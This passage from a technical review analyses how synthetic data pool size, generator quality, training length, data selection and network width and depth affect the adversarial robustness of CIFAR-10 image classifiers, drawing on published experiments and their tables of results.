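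Repeating images starts to reduce accuracy well before it causes overfitting. With 1 million generated images, accuracy did not decline at the end of training, yet larger pools still gave slightly better networks. Part of the improvement from 1 million to 5 million images may have another cause, because Wang and colleagues filtered only the smaller pool. They generated 5 million images and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier recognised most confidently.

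### Is the network too small?

Wang and colleagues concluded that images beyond the first 500,000 brought no significant improvement because WRN-28-10 lacks the capacity to use them. Their conclusion is reasonable given the table, but counting the images gives a simpler explanation for the lack of improvement.

Each run draws only 14 million generated images, so most of a 50-million pool goes unused at every network size. If the sampler avoids repeats where possible, the 20-million and 50-million runs are the same experiment, since neither repeats a generated image. If it draws at random with replacement, the runs use roughly 10 million and 12 million different images. Either way, the last row of the table provides almost no evidence about the benefit of training on 50 million images.

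Longer runs test whether WRN-28-10 had reached its capacity at about 64%, since more training on the same images would not help if it had. Wang and colleagues trained it on a pool of 5 million images and got 64.25% after 400 epochs, 65.53% after 800 and 66.34% after 1,600. They also raised the batch size (the number of images per training update) from 512 to 1,024 and then 2,048, so the gains may not come from longer training alone.

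Their results on batch size are hard to reconcile. In one set of 400-epoch runs with 5 million generated images, accuracy improved from 65.21% at a batch size of 512 to 65.50% at 2,048. But other runs that appear to have the same settings as the 512 run scored 64.05% and 64.25%, about a point lower. With a pool of 20 million images, the larger batch scored 0.6 points lower than the smaller one after 400 epochs. Repeated runs differ by only about 0.12 points, which is too little to explain these gaps.

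### Longer training on a large pool

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test, training six WRN-28-10 networks for between 400 and 2,400 epochs with the batch size fixed at 2,048 and the pool at 20 million images. The training mix was 20% real images and 80% generated ones.

| Epochs | Images seen | Average uses of each generated image | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
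| 400 | 20 million | 0.8 | 63.69 | 64.65 |
| 800 | 40 million | 1.6 | 65.66 | 66.61 |
| 1,200 | 60 million | 2.4 | 66.31 | 67.45 |
| 1,600 | 80 million | 3.2 | 67.14 | 68.05 |
| 2,000 | 100 million | 4.0 | 67.22 | 68.32 |
| 2,400 | 120 million | 4.8 | 67.31 | 68.43 |

The longest run took about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six times as many as the shortest, and scored 3.6 points higher. The network therefore had the capacity to improve by at least three points beyond 64%, where it had seemed to reach its limit. None of the six runs showed robust overfitting, even though the longest used each real image 480 times. When Wang and colleagues doubled the training time without any generated images, the best checkpoint came at almost the same epoch (88 instead of 86) and was 1.4 points worse.

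Progress slowed sharply after 1,600 epochs. The last 800 epochs added 0.17 points under AutoAttack, which is within the noise of single runs, and 0.38 under PGD. Repeated images are unlikely to explain the slowdown, even though the network was by then seeing each generated image for the fourth or fifth time. After 1,600 epochs, the result was 67.17% with 50 million generated images, each seen 1.3 times on average, and 67.14% with 20 million, each seen 3.2 times.

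Together, the runs show how the value of a larger pool depends on the length of training. Accuracies are again for WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack. The batch size is 512 in the first column, 1,024 or 2,048 in the second, and 2,048 in the others.

| Generated images in the pool | 20 million seen | 40 million seen | 80 million seen | 120 million seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 53.13 | | |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.96 | | |
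| 5 million | 64.25 | 65.53 | 66.34 | |
| 20 million | 64.27 | 65.66 | 67.14 | 67.31 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | | 67.17 | |

In the shortest runs, a pool of 5 million synthetic images works as well as one of 20 million, but after training on 80 million images it is 0.8 points behind. Doubling the length of training from 20 million to 40 million images adds 0.6 points with a pool of 1 million and more than twice that with 5 million. The pool should therefore grow with the length of the run, but not every image has to be new. In these experiments, enlarging the pool further brought little benefit once each generated image appeared only about three times. Bartoldson and colleagues also repeated images in their record run, making one and a half to two passes over each set of synthetic images.

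### Two kinds of diminishing returns

"Diminishing returns from synthetic data" can refer to two curves. One shows the effect of enlarging the pool while training compute stays fixed. Each doubling of the pool added an average of 2.1 points between 50,000 and 500,000 generated images, 0.4 between 500,000 and 5 million, and 0.14 between 5 million and 50 million. This curve must eventually level off because a training run of fixed length draws a limited number of images.

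The other curve shows what happens when the network processes more images during training and compute grows in proportion. With a pool of 20 million images, doubling the number processed from 20 million to 40 million added 2.0 points, and doubling it again to 80 million added 1.5. From 80 million to 120 million, the gain was about 0.3 points per doubling under AutoAttack and 0.65 under PGD. Arithmetic alone doesn't determine where this curve flattens, so its shape does provide information about the network, the generator or the training recipe.

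The two kinds of doubling also take different amounts of compute. At the sampling speed that Wang and colleagues measured, going from 5 million to 10 million generated images takes about 44 hours on one A100 processor and adds 0.14 points. Going from 400 to 800 epochs on WRN-28-10 takes about 92 hours and adds 2.0 points. Generating a pool of 50 million images takes about 437 hours, nearly five times as long as the 400-epoch run, which uses less than a third of that pool. Anyone who has to generate the images should first decide how long to train and then size the pool to match. Those who can download them, as many can for CIFAR-10, avoid the generation time and have little reason to use a smaller pool.

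### The same generator with a larger network

For WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues reported three runs, in which they increased the pool of synthetic data and the length of training together. The batch size was 512 in the first two runs and 1,024 in the third.

| Generated images in the pool | Epochs | Images seen | Training FLOPs | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
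| 1 million | 400 | 20 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| 5 million | 800 | 40 million | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 92.58 | 67.92 |
| 50 million | 2,000 | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The last of these was the first adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to pass 90% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy without outside images. The 5.2-point rise cannot be attributed to the fiftyfold increase in generated images alone, because the network also trained five times as long. The WRN-28-10 results suggest that most of the extra images would have brought no benefit without the longer training.

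The larger network did not level off over this range. From 40 million to 100 million images seen, it gained 2.1 points per doubling, while WRN-28-10, whose pool stayed at 20 million, gained 1.2. Limited capacity does not explain the results of the 400-epoch runs, which were too short, but it may well be part of the reason that WRN-28-10 stalls after 80 million images. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the larger network's pool grew tenfold between its last two runs.

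However, the 2,400-epoch run of WRN-28-10 scored 67.31% with about a fifth less compute than the shortest run of WRN-70-16, which scored 65.54%. The smaller network used a pool of 20 million synthetic samples instead of 1 million. In 400-epoch runs on WRN-28-10, that difference was worth 0.9 points, or about half of the gap. At this budget, training the smaller network for longer seems to work better than training the larger one.

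### Choosing which images to keep

Except in the filtered pool, every generated image in these experiments is treated as equally useful. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) tried to use fewer images by choosing those near the decision boundary. Their best method applies k-means clustering to the network's internal features and favours images whose cluster membership is most uncertain. It also keeps some easier images so that the network doesn't overfit to the boundary. They got nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the extra data. On SVHN, a selected tenth of the generated images worked about as well as the full set.

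They also cut total running time by a factor of three to four compared with training to convergence on the full set, which they say usually takes two to four times as many epochs as training without extra data. The saving comes from faster convergence, since a smaller pool doesn't reduce the compute per training step.

This filter does nearly the opposite of the one used by Wang and colleagues, who kept the images that a classifier labeled most confidently. Those images probably have the right labels, but they are also more likely to lie far from the decision boundary, where they do little to improve robustness. Selection may also help less in long runs. A pool of 5 million unselected images was large enough for a run that processed 20 million images, including repeats, but not for one that processed 80 million, and a selected subset would eventually have the same problem with repetition.

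### Learning from the generator's internal features

A diffusion model contains more than the images that one can sample from it. To remove noise from a picture it has to compute features of what the picture shows, and Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, used those features as an additional training signal. Their method, diffusion representation alignment, runs each training image with a little added noise through the frozen EDM model and records activations from the middle of the network. The classifier processes the attacked version of the same image, and a small extra network, g, translates its features into the generator's format. The training loss becomes

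L = L_AT − λ · cos( g(h(x + δ)), h_EDM(x) )

where L_AT is the usual adversarial loss, h and h_EDM are the two sets of features, cos is their cosine similarity and λ is 1.2. The classifier is thus rewarded for features that stay close to the generator's even under attack. After training, one discards both the generator and g, so the finished classifier is no slower to run.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with no generated images and with pools of 1, 20 and 50 million. They used WideResNets and ViT-B/2, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of 2-by-2-pixel patches.

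| Network | Generated images in the pool | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy without alignment (%) | With alignment (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 200 | 55.27 | 57.71 | 2.44 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35 | 64.09 | 0.74 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31 | 67.86 | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.41 | 67.68 | 1.27 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31 | 72.03 | 0.72 |

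Within each family of networks, the gain shrinks as data and training increase, but it doesn't vanish. Most of the drop among the WideResNets comes with the first million images, and the later fall from 0.74 to 0.55 is small enough to be noise. The true shrinkage could be slightly larger, because Huang and colleagues used features at two noise levels instead of one to align the classifier for pools above 1 million images, which helped a little. Clean accuracy also rose in every row, by 0.7 to 4.6 points.

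Some of the benefit of alignment could have come from any additional target, so two substitutes for EDM's features were tested on WRN-28-10 with a million generated images. Robust accuracy was 63.35% without alignment and 64.09% with EDM's features. Accuracy was 62.62% with features from a classifier that had the same architecture as EDM's encoder and was trained on equally noisy images. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, gave 63.60%. EDM's features, like its samples, derive only from the CIFAR-10 training images.

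The benefits of the features and the samples seem to overlap only partly. Huang and colleagues counted the independent feature directions a network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A network trained with ordinary adversarial training needed 14. Adding generated images reduced the number to 11, alignment alone raised it to 42, and using both gave 15.

Alignment adds about 4% to training time on CIFAR-10, so it takes little compute compared with longer training. For WRN-28-10 with a pool of 1 million, doubling the number of epochs gave 63.96%, slightly less than alignment achieved at the original length. In the 20-million setting, alignment added 0.55 points, while the last 50% increase in training had added 0.17. ViT-B/2 still gained about 2.5 points per doubling of training between its two settings, partly because of the larger pool. At that rate, alignment at 500 epochs gave the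 same improvement as roughly 40% more compute.

Using more varied images can take even less compute than alignment. Switching from the filtered pool of 1 million images to an unfiltered pool of 5 million gave WRN-28-10 64.05%, practically the same as alignment, with no extra training compute. It needed no extra sampling either, since creating the filtered pool had already required 5 million images. Alignment is also a one-off improvement, whereas someone with a larger budget can keep adding images and epochs, so it makes most sense to add alignment to a large pool and a long run.

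## Experiments that vary the quality of synthetic data

Some synthetic images improve robustness far more than others. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 separately with a million images from each of five generators, all fitted only to the CIFAR-10 training set, and got robust accuracies from 55.4% to 60.7%. Ten runs without synthetic images averaged 54.4%. Each run processed 20 million images, so for the same training compute, the best generator added about 6 percentage points and the worst added about 1.

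### Five generators compared

The crudest of the five models is a Gaussian fit to each class, which produces blurry images. VDVAE, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress images into a code and rebuild them from it. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. DDPM is an early diffusion model.

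| Generator | FID | Generated images closest to another generated image (%) | Test images covered (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 99.65 | 12.24 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89 | 33.76 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22 | 39.06 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65 | 48.29 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54 | 49.10 | 60.73 |

For the two middle columns, Gowal and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour test like the one Rebuffi and colleagues had applied to mixup and DDPM images, again with 10,000 images from each source. They measured distances between images using Inception features reduced to 100 numbers per image. Complementarity describes which source the generated images' nearest neighbours come from. With an ideal generator, a third would come from each. Too many training neighbours suggest copying, and too many generated ones suggest images that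 are unrealistic or too alike. Coverage is the share of real images that are the nearest real neighbour of at least one generated image. Even 10,000 real training images cover only 52% of the test set, so DDPM's coverage is close to the practical maximum.

Both measures rank the five generators correctly but predict the size of the gain poorly. BigGAN covers three times as much of the test set as the Gaussian fit, but its gain is only 0.6 points larger. DDPM covers less than one percentage point more of the test set than StyleGAN2, but its gain is 2.6 points larger.

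StyleGAN2 images improve robust accuracy less than DDPM images do, despite StyleGAN2's better FID. Gowal and colleagues suspected slight memorisation, because StyleGAN2's images cover 50.2% of the training sample but 48.3% of the test set, while DDPM's cover 49.1% of each. This small gap is weak evidence that memorisation explains such a large difference in accuracy, and they warned that distances between Inception features are inaccurate. FID did predict the gains in clean accuracy, which were up to 3.45 points for StyleGAN2, 2.05 for DDPM and 1.27 for BigGAN, with no gain for VDVAE.

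### A measure that includes the attack

FID predicted robust accuracy less well in a comparison of seven generators by Sehwag and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on a million generated images and no real ones. DDPM images gave 53.1% robust accuracy, more than the 48.7% from the 50,000 real images. The other six generators gave between 32.4% and 45.0%. A GAN with an FID of 4.61 came last, and another with the worst FID, 12.96, came third. On average, ranking the generators by FID put each one 1.7 places from its actual rank, compared with about 2.3 for a random ranking.

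Their alternative, called ARC, measures how well a classifier can tell generated images from real ones when an attacker may alter both. They trained a classifier at each of several attack sizes, and took the area between the curve of accuracy against attack size and the 50% line. Without an attack, even a four-layer network separated every generator's images from real ones almost perfectly. Very small attacks made DDPM images nearly indistinguishable from real ones. ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, with 0.06 for DDPM and 0.32 for StyleGAN.

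This probably works because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes smaller than the attack, so tiny artefacts in a generated image do little harm, while larger differences from real images still matter. ARC takes more compute than FID because each attack size needs its own adversarially trained classifier. A low ARC also doesn't guarantee that robustness will carry over to real images. Sehwag and colleagues proved that the conditional Wasserstein distance, which caps the robustness lost in going from generated to real images, is at least four times ARC, but it could be much larger.

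### More images from a narrow generator

Gowal and colleagues also trained WRN-28-10 on generated images alone and varied the number of images. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 58.4% with a million DDPM images and 43.3% with a million BigGAN images. The BigGAN result was 11 points lower than the result with the 50,000 real images.

They then tested each network on 10,000 new images from the generator used in its training. The DDPM-trained network scored about 64%, 5.74 points higher than on real images. The BigGAN-trained network scored about 95%, 51.61 points higher than on real images.

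More BigGAN images would be nearly useless. The network trained on them already scores 95% on BigGAN images, so it can gain at most five points there. Its score on real images is 52 points lower because BigGAN's images differ from real ones, and generating more of them does not change that difference. The DDPM-trained network can still gain up to 36 points on its generator's images, and much more of any improvement should carry over to real images.

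BigGAN may be less narrow than this test suggests. Gowal and colleagues filtered the BigGAN and VDVAE images by classifier confidence, keeping one in five, but did not filter the DDPM images. BigGAN's FID worsened from 11.07 before filtering to 13.78 for the final set, so the filter may have removed some useful variety. VDVAE's FID improved from 36.88 to 26.44.

### Sampling steps

A cleaner way to vary quality is to keep one diffusion model and change the number of denoising steps. Wang and colleagues did this with EDM, and in every run they trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with a million selected images. They tested a class-conditional version, which generates images of a requested class, and an unconditional version, whose images a classifier labels afterwards. The sampling times in the table are for the class-conditional model, in A100 processor-hours per million images.

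| Steps | Sampling time | FID, class-conditional | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | FID, unconditional | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 35.54 | 57.78 | 37.78 | 57.19 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.48 | 62.81 | 2.64 | 61.92 |
| 15 | 6.5 | 1.85 | 63.24 | 2.00 | 62.31 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 1.82 | 63.35 | 1.96 | 62.45 |
| 40 | 17.6 | 1.88 | 63.03 | 2.01 | 62.24 |

Going from 5 to 10 sampling steps adds five points. Going from 10 to 20 adds only 0.54, and the 0.11 points gained between 15 and 20 steps are within the noise of repeated runs. At 40 steps, sampling takes twice as long as at 20 and the images are slightly worse.

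The last gain is small mainly because FID could not fall much further. Each halving of FID added about 1.3 points between 5 and 10 steps and about 1.2 between 10 and 20. The five-step figures are approximate, since both networks scored slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is normally the weaker attack.

For a large pool, gaining half a point can still take a lot of compute. Sampling 50 million images with 10 steps instead of 20 would save about 220 processor-hours, enough to train WRN-28-10 for roughly 960 more epochs. However, Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps only in 400-epoch runs, and poorer images might do more harm in longer runs.

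FID values from different generators are much harder to compare. EDM's five-step images have an FID of 35.5 and gave 57.8% robust accuracy, while BigGAN's have an FID of 13.8 and gave 56.0%, although the two groups' networks were equally robust without synthetic data. This is probably because stopping EDM early leaves its images rough but varied, whereas BigGAN's look better but are too alike. FID combines both faults in one number, and lack of variety seems to harm adversarial training more.

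### Better images against more images

WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy when trained with 1 million EDM images for 400 epochs. Gowal and colleagues had earlier reached 63.38% with the same network, using 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. The EDM run used a fifth of the training compute, and its clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher.

The generator may not account for all of the improvement, because the training recipes also differed. After the same number of epochs, a million DDPM images gave 60.73% and unconditional EDM images gave 62.45%. A classifier labeled the images in both cases. By this comparison, the generator and changes in the recipe, including the selection of images, together added about 1.7 points, and class-conditional generation added another 0.9.

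Long training is still necessary with better images. The table compares published runs from the two groups, matched by number of images seen. The shorter runs used pools of 1 million images. The longer DDPM runs used 100 million, while the longer EDM runs used 20 million for the smaller network and 50 million for the larger.

| Network | Images seen | Robust accuracy with DDPM images (%) | With EDM images (%) | Difference (points) |
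|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 60.73 | 63.35 | 2.62 |
| WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 63.38 | 67.22 | 3.84 |
| WRN-70-16 | 20 million | 63.58 | 65.54 | 1.96 |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 66.10 | 70.69 | 4.59 |

For both networks, the advantage of the newer images grows with the length of training. Longer training brings a network closer to the best performance its training images allow. This evidence suggests that a better generator is more valuable when the training budget is larger.

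The table only partly supports the idea that a large network can make up for a poor generator. Gowal and colleagues had tested this idea by treating BigGAN's distribution as the real one. They trained networks on 99% Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images, then tested them on new BigGAN images. When the 1% covered all ten classes, WRN-70-16 beat ResNet-18 by 17.4 points. The difference shrank as the share of BigGAN images rose, and with a large enough share even ResNet-18 made almost no errors.

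In the table, the larger network gains less than the smaller one from the better generator at 20 million images, but more at 100 million. BigGAN images are so easy that a small network can classify them well once it has trained on enough of them, and a larger network does not help. Real CIFAR-10 images are much harder to classify, so extra capacity can still help when the training images are good.

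A small network trained with good synthetic images can also outperform a much larger one trained without them. Sehwag and colleagues reached 55.7% with DDPM images and a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters. An earlier WRN-34-20, with 16 times as many parameters, had reached 53.4% without synthetic images. Sehwag and colleagues used equal numbers of real and synthetic images in each batch, which doubled the training time, but the larger network adds far more compute than that.

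### Real images in the mix, and labels

Images from a poorer generator need to be mixed with a larger share of real ones. With the Gaussian fit, Gowal and colleagues got the best result when 80% of each batch was real, and accuracy fell when less than half was real. With 1 million EDM images, Wang and colleagues found that 30% real images worked best. With 5 million, 20% beat 30% in three pairs of runs, by 0.20, 0.13 and 0.05 points, the last well within the noise. A higher share of real images makes the training data more realistic but repeats the same 50,000 pictures more often. A run that processes 20 million images uses each real image 320 times at an 80% share and 80 times at a 20% share.

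The mix of real and synthetic data may explain part of why two studies disagree about StyleGAN images. Gowal and colleagues, who tuned the proportion separately for each generator, found that these images raised robust accuracy by 3.7 points. Sehwag and colleagues, who report a single weighting, found that StyleGAN images lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 53.1% to 52.5%, while DDPM images raised it to 60.6%.

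Labels affect the result independently of how the images look. In Wang and colleagues' tests, class-conditional generation beat unconditional generation by 0.6 to 0.9 points at every number of steps. A slightly better FID does not explain this, because class-conditional images made with 10 steps gave higher robust accuracy than unconditional ones made with 20 (62.81% against 62.45%) despite a worse FID (2.48 against 1.96). FID is calculated without labels, so it does not measure whether an image of a cat is labeled "dog".

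Badly labelled images still help, as one would expect if part of the TRADES loss needs no labels. When Gowal and colleagues labelled a million DDPM images with a 74.5% accurate classifier instead of their 95.7% accurate one, robust accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.2% for WRN-28-10 and from 63.6% to 59.8% for WRN-70-16. Both networks were still more robust than any earlier network trained without extra data. The larger network lost more accuracy, possibly because it can fit more of the wrong labels.

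### Selecting and guiding images

If some images are more useful than others, a smaller set of the best ones might match a large random set. In *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) tested this at a fixed number of training steps. They favoured images for which the network's probability for the labelled class varied more during training. To score each image, they took the standard deviation of that probability over ten epochs and averaged it over the whole run.

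Scoring every image this way would require training on all of them first, which the selection is meant to avoid. Nieth and colleagues therefore scored a sample that included 100,000 synthetic images and gave every remaining image the average score of its nearest neighbours in a feature space. They then kept half of a pool of 2 million EDM images and trained WRN-28-10 with Wang and colleagues' recipe.

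| How the 1 million images were chosen | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.13 |
| Highest classifier confidence (Wang and colleagues) | 63.35 |
| Highest uncertainty score overall | 62.29 |
| Highest uncertainty score within each class | 63.56 |

The best selection method beats random selection by 0.43 points. Choosing the highest-scoring images overall does worse than random selection, probably because it takes too many images from the difficult classes. Confidence filtering adds 0.22 points here, but it was 0.8 points worse than random selection under an attack that limits the Euclidean length of the change (79.98% against 80.79%). At the same training compute, a pool of 5 million unselected images gave 64.05% or more, better than any selected set of 1 million.

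Pruning also works only when there is a surplus of images. On the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, dropping the lowest-scoring quarter reduced robust accuracy from 54.2% to 52.6%. Dropping the lowest-scoring half reduced it to 41.0%, compared with 44.9% after dropping a random half.

Sehwag and colleagues preferred synthetic images that their attack-resistant classifier was least able to distinguish from real ones. This improved on random selection by an average of 0.5 points under one type of attack and 0.2 under another.

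Another drawback of selecting images after sampling is that the discarded images must still be generated. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this in a second version of their method by fine-tuning a diffusion model to generate images near the decision boundary directly. This reduced the amount of data needed by about as much as selection did.

Another approach is to steer each image during generation. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022) added a term to every denoising step that pushes the features of different images apart. They motivated this with a version of the two-Gaussian problem in which the centres of the synthetic classes are c times as far apart as the real ones. In that problem, the number of synthetic examples sufficient for robust accuracy is proportional to 1/c.

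In a simulation with 100 dimensions, making each synthetic example more informative helped more when there were fewer examples. Raising c, which makes each example more informative, from 1 to 1.5 increased robust accuracy from 65.6% to 76.0% with 10 synthetic examples, but only from 82.4% to 83.4% with 100 examples.

The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller still. With a fast sampler for DDPM, guidance raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 0.31 points with 50,000 synthetic images, 0.41 with 200,000 and 0.14 with a million. With the original, slower sampler, the changes were −0.12, 0.34 and 0.71 points. Without guidance, increasing the number of images from 50,000 to 200,000 added 1.5 points with the fast sampler and 2.0 with the slow one.

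## Experiments that vary width and depth

Researchers can also use their compute to train a larger network. When they had only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to train on, this was nearly the only good use for extra compute, because longer training led to robust overfitting. In most experiments, larger networks are more robust, but results conflict on the value of width, and few of the experiments compare networks at equal compute.

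### How width and depth enter the cost

A WideResNet of depth d has (d − 4)/6 blocks in each of its three groups of layers, and each block contains two convolutional layers. A 3-by-3 convolution from c channels to c channels has 9c² weights, and the groups have 16w, 32w and 64w channels. Adding up the weights, with a correction for the smaller first layer of each group, gives

N ≈ 16,100 · (d − 5.4) · w²

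The formula's results are within about a million parameters of the sizes that Bartoldson and colleagues list for the eight networks in their scaling study. The smallest of these, WRN-28-4, has 6 million parameters. Tripling its width gives WRN-28-12, with 53 million, while nearly tripling its depth gives WRN-82-4, with only 20 million.

If all three groups have the same number of blocks and the same width multiplier, training compute per image is proportional to N, so the same ratios apply to compute. Every block takes about the same compute, because blocks with more weights use each weight at fewer positions. Removing a block from the last group therefore removes far more parameters than removing one from the first, but reduces compute by about the same amount.

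### A grid of twelve networks

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained WideResNets of four depths and three widths. They used standard adversarial training with 10 attack steps, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 additional real images. Each cell of the table gives robust accuracy in percent, first without the additional images and then with them. The evaluation combined the main AutoAttack methods with another strong attack.

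| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 / 58.41 | 51.79 / 59.81 | 51.78 / 59.90 |
| 34 | 51.18 / 58.52 | 51.12 / 59.61 | 52.91 / 60.90 |
| 40 | 51.89 / 59.47 | 52.18 / 60.44 | 53.19 / 60.97 |
| 46 | 52.02 / 59.40 | 52.74 / 60.56 | 53.24 / 61.14 |

Every network processed the same number of images, 10 million without the outside images and 20 million with them, so the larger networks used more compute. WRN-46-20 has about seven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10 and scores 2.4 points higher without outside images and 2.7 points higher with them, or a little under one point per doubling of compute. Longer training on generated images added more in Wang and colleagues' runs with WRN-28-10, at 1.5 to 2 points for each of the first two doublings.

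The outside images helped networks of every size by a similar amount, between 7.3 and 8.5 points. The average gain was 7.5 points at width 10 and 7.9 at width 20.

WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 allow a fair comparison of depth with width because both have about 147 million parameters and took about five hours to train. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, scored 0.96 points higher without outside images and 0.66 points higher with them. Ten repeated runs of WRN-28-10 had a spread of about 0.25 points, so the first difference is probably real and the second is less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues describe network size by a single number, N, in their scaling laws, but this pair suggests that the scores of two networks with the same N can still differ by up to about a point.

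Gowal and colleagues also tested using more compute for attack steps and longer training. Raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 16 added about half a point of robust accuracy. In standard adversarial training, this increases the compute per image by 52%, from 23 forward passes to 35. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-40-10 takes 53% more compute and added 1.1 points, about twice as much. Doubling training from 200 to 400 epochs without outside images lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points, and doubling it from 400 to 800 epochs with outside images lowered it by 1.43 points.

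### Very deep networks

The strongest evidence for depth comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) added layers to ResNet-152, a 152-layer network. Increasing the depth to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 points with adversarial training, but raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points with ordinary training. Ordinary training gained little beyond 200 layers, whereas accuracy under attack was still improving at 638.

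Xie and Yuille concluded that networks that are deep for ordinary classification are too shallow to fit adversarial images. But they trained every network for 110 epochs, so the 638-layer network used roughly four times as much compute as the 152-layer one. The experiment doesn't show whether a shallower or wider network could have done as well with the same compute. The attack also differed from the usual one on CIFAR-10. It could change each pixel value by up to 16 instead of 8, but it succeeded only if the network predicted a randomly chosen wrong class.

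### Width and the robustness penalty

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that extra width can be counterproductive if the training loss is not adjusted. They measured perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted class, correct or not, stays the same under every permitted change. In their experiments, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but lower stability.

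The weight β in the TRADES loss controls the balance between accuracy on clean images and robustness to adversarial perturbations. Researchers had often chosen β on a small network and reused it for larger ones. Wu and colleagues instead tried six values, from 6 to 21, on WRN-34 networks of three widths. They trained each network for 100 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images and measured its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

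| Width | Parameters | Stability at β = 6 (%) | Robust accuracy at β = 6 (%) | Best β | Robust accuracy at best β (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | 69.33 | 47.81 | 9 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 11.5 million | 68.27 | 54.45 | 12 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 46 million | 67.25 | 54.18 | 18 | 56.43 |

At β = 6, the usual value, the widest network is slightly less robust than the one half as wide, despite using four times the compute. With the best β for each network, the widest is 0.8 points more robust.

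The apparent harm from width may come from the choice of attack. Wu and colleagues also tested the networks with three other attacks, including AutoAttack's FAB and Square. At β = 6, the widest network beat the middle one under all three, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. A poorly chosen β therefore seems to reduce the benefit of width without reversing it. Under FAB, raising β to its best value added 1.4 points for the widest network and 0.4 for the middle one.

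Tuning β by trying all six values on WRN-34-10 took 192 GPU-hours. Wu and colleagues reduced this to 50 by tuning β on a very thin network and recording the ratio between the clean loss and the robustness penalty at the end of training. They then adjusted β during the wide network's training to keep that ratio about the same. This method reached 56.46%, as good as the full search.

They used the same method with extra unlabeled images. WRN-28-10 reached 60.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, and WRN-28-20 reached 61.84%. Doubling the width added 1.8 points, which is close to the 1.5-point difference between the same two networks in Gowal and colleagues' grid.

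Bartoldson and colleagues kept β at 5 for every network in their scaling study. If the best β also rises with width when synthetic data is plentiful, their widest networks were less robust than they could have been, and the comparison slightly favoured narrow ones. Wu and colleagues searched for the best β using only the 50,000 original images, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

### Trimming the last group of layers

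In the grid of twelve networks, all three groups of layers grew together. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the groups separately in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 125 versions of WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each group. The standard version, with five blocks in each group, ranked 45th of the 125 under a 20-step PGD attack. The best version had nine blocks in the first group, seven in the second and one in the last, and scored about 54% with half the parameters of the standard network.

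The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last group. In separate tests that changed one group at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two groups reduced robustness, while removing them from the last group improved it. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than those with over 80 million. Huang and colleagues concluded that more parameters do not necessarily help.

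Parameter count is a poor measure of compute here, so this result may not contradict the grid. The best network has 17 blocks to the standard network's 15, so it takes about 14% more compute despite having half as many parameters. A network with 9, 7 and 1 blocks takes nearly four times as much compute as one with 1, 1 and 3 blocks, though both have about 22 million parameters. Differences in compute may therefore explain some of the gap of about 6 points that Huang and colleagues found among networks with roughly 20 million parameters.

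Calculated parameter counts show that a network in the experiment needed nine blocks in its last group, the maximum, to exceed 80 million parameters. Extra blocks did the most harm in that group, so the poor results of the largest networks are weak evidence about the effect of enlarging all three groups together.

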